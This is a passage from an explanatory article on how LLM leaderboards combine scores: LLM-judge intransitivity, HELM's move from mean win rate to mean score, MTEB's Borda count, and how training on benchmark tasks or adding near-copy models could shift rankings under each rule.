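Xu and colleagues also looked for intransitive preferences on single instructions, such as when the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, this happened on about 4% of instructions for three models of clearly different quality and 8.5% for three similar ones. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, the rate was between 21% and 23% regardless of which models were compared.

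Much of this intransitivity came from the order of the answers. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the order affected at least one of the three comparisons on more than 96% of instructions. But GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes intransitive even when the order made no difference. The intransitive cases largely averaged out in the overall win rates, and the 20 models formed no cycles.

Xu and colleagues recommend replacing the fixed baseline with a round-robin, in which every model meets every other, and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results. They compared the rankings from both methods with the human-vote ranking on Chatbot Arena, after adjusting for the judge's preference for longer answers. The fixed baseline put 17 of the 190 pairs of models in a different order from Chatbot Arena, and the round-robin put 13 in a different order (Kendall correlations of 82.1% and 86.3%). The length adjustment made a larger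 difference than the change of method. Without it, the counts were 35 and 30.

The round-robin also makes the ranking depend on the pool of models again, because the judge's preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. With a judge like this, a leaderboard's ranking depends either on one chosen opponent or on every model entered.

### What leaderboards use in 2026

HELM made mean win rate popular, but its newer leaderboards do not use it. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) ranks models by their mean score on seven Arabic-language tests, and HELM Long Context (September 2025) also uses the mean score.

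The change began in March 2025 with HELM Capabilities, which compared 22 models on five tasks. Stanford CRFM said it made the change because mean win rate depends on which models are compared, and because small variations in scores can change the order of models on a task.

The original objection to averaging was that HELM's tasks used different metrics. HELM Capabilities largely avoids this problem. Four of its five metrics are rates of correct or compliant answers. The fifth, for a dialogue test called WildBench, is a rating from 1 to 10, which Stanford CRFM rescales so that 1 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1.

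Scores on HELM Long Context vary more from task to task. On three of its five tasks, they mostly lie between 0.35 and 0.97. On the other two, the highest scores are 0.176 for summarizing novels, which is scored by word overlap with a reference summary, and 0.256 for MRCR, a test of finding the right passage in a long conversation. The table shows the top five of the 11 models, with mean win rates recomputed from the published scores of all 11, counting a tie as half a win.

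| Model | SQuAD | HotPotQA | Multiple choice | Summaries | MRCR | Mean score | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.588 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.160 | 0.208 | 0.530 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.151 | 0.216 | 0.527 | 0.70 |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.146 | 0.256 | 0.525 | 0.67 |
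| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.161 | 0.215 | 0.519 | 0.72 |

GPT-4.1 is first, Gemini 2.0 Flash third and Palmyra X5 fourth by both mean score and mean win rate. But GPT-4.1 mini is second by mean score and fifth by mean win rate, and Maverick is the reverse. Maverick beats GPT-4.1 mini on three of the five tasks, two of them by less than 0.01. GPT-4.1 mini has the higher average because it leads by 0.09 on HotPotQA, a question-answering test.

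This table also contains an example of the pool dependence that Stanford CRFM wanted to avoid. Maverick and Gemini 2.0 Flash each beat the other on two tasks and tie on HotPotQA. Maverick has the higher mean win rate only because the pool includes Google's smaller model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Flash Lite does worse than Maverick on all five tasks, but it beats Gemini 2.0 Flash on summaries by 0.155 to 0.151. Without it, Maverick and Gemini 2.0 Flash would share second place, with 31 wins each out of 45. The mean scores are the same with or without Flash Lite.

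The average may not give the right order either. Each task has only 100 test items, so an accuracy of 0.55 has a standard error of about 0.05. The models in second to fifth place have mean scores within 0.011 of one another.

MTEB has moved in the opposite direction, from averaging scores to the Borda count, so adding a model can now reorder the others. *Maintaining MTEB* (2025) describes it as an evaluation package with an open leaderboard. In 2024, Zhang and Hardt included it among the benchmarks that average scores. By May 2026, Gordienko and colleagues, in their paper on rigging benchmarks, named it as the most notable user of the Borda count.

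| Leaderboard | Rule | Can an added model reorder two others? |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities, Long Context and Arabic | Mean score | No |
| AlpacaEval (as of 2025) | Win rate against a fixed baseline | No |
| MTEB (as of May 2026) | Borda count | Yes |
| Arena | Bradley–Terry scores from human votes | Yes, if the votes don't fit the model |

### Training on the benchmark's tasks

Another weakness to consider when choosing a rule, besides pool dependence, is that a developer can raise a model's rank by training it on the benchmark's questions. Gordienko and colleagues asked how many tasks a developer would have to train on to take first place under each rule, and found that mean win rate required the most.

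They treated each model in turn as the developer's model. Training on a task raised the model's score on that task to 100% and left all other scores unchanged. They then calculated the smallest number of tasks the model would have to train on to reach first place, counting ties for first. The table shows the number needed for the median model.

| Rule | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) | MMLU (57 subjects) |
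|---|---|---|
| Average score | 13 (54%) | 16 (28%) |
| Median score | 12 (50%) | 23 (40%) |
| Pairwise majority | 12 (50%) | 29 (51%) |
| Mean win rate | 22 (92%) | 44.5 (78%) |

Under pairwise majority, a model that comes first on half of the tasks at least draws with every rival, so it never needs more than half. The median model needed this maximum on both BIG-Bench Hard (12 tasks) and MMLU (29 subjects).

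An invented example shows why A must train on more tasks to overtake B under mean win rate than under mean score. On each of 24 tasks, B comes first with a score of 75 and A comes tenth with 50, so A trails by 25 points and nine places. Training on a task raises A's score on it to 100, which puts A 25 points but only one place above B.

| Rule | On a task A has trained on | On any other task | Tasks A needs |
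|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | A leads by 25 points | B leads by 25 points | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | A wins | B wins | 12 |
| Mean win rate | A leads by 1 win | B leads by 9 wins | 22 |

Under the average, a perfect score on one task makes up for a poor score on another. Under mean win rate, however high A scores on a task where B was first, A can lead B by only one win there. A still trails B by nine wins on each task it hasn't trained on, so it has to train on almost every task to overtake B.

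A developer can also raise A's mean win rate relative to B's, without changing A's own results, by adding near-copies that A beats and B doesn't. Mean win rate limits how much a very high score can help a model, but it doesn't limit how many such opponents a developer can add. The average score doesn't depend on other models, but it gives full credit for a score that comes from training on the test.

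Suppose A's developer combines the two methods by adding eight near-copies of A, all trained on the same tasks. On those tasks, A and its copies finish above B, so A's lead grows from one win to nine. On the other tasks, A and B both beat all the copies, so B's lead stays at nine. A then needs 12 tasks, the same as under the average. Gordienko and colleagues kept the rest of the pool fixed, so their figures don't cover this combination. In a pool as large as the 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, two models can be hundreds of places apart on a task, and a developer might need hundreds of copies.

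The advantage of mean win rate is also less clear among the strongest models, where cheating is most likely to affect who comes first. On BIG-Bench Hard, when models are ranked by average score, 0.98% of them could reach first place by training on at most five tasks. The figure was 0.49% under mean win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority, and these two figures have overlapping confidence intervals. On MMLU, with 22 models, the figure was 14% (three models) under the average and 5% (one model) under each of the other two rules. That one model is the existing leader, which needs no training.

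The experiment deliberately makes assumptions that favor the developer. In practice, training on leaked questions may raise a score only partly and may make the model worse at other tasks. But the large gap for the median model does not seem to come from families of similar models. When Gordienko and colleagues kept only the best model from each of the 718 accounts on BIG-Bench Hard, the medians barely changed.
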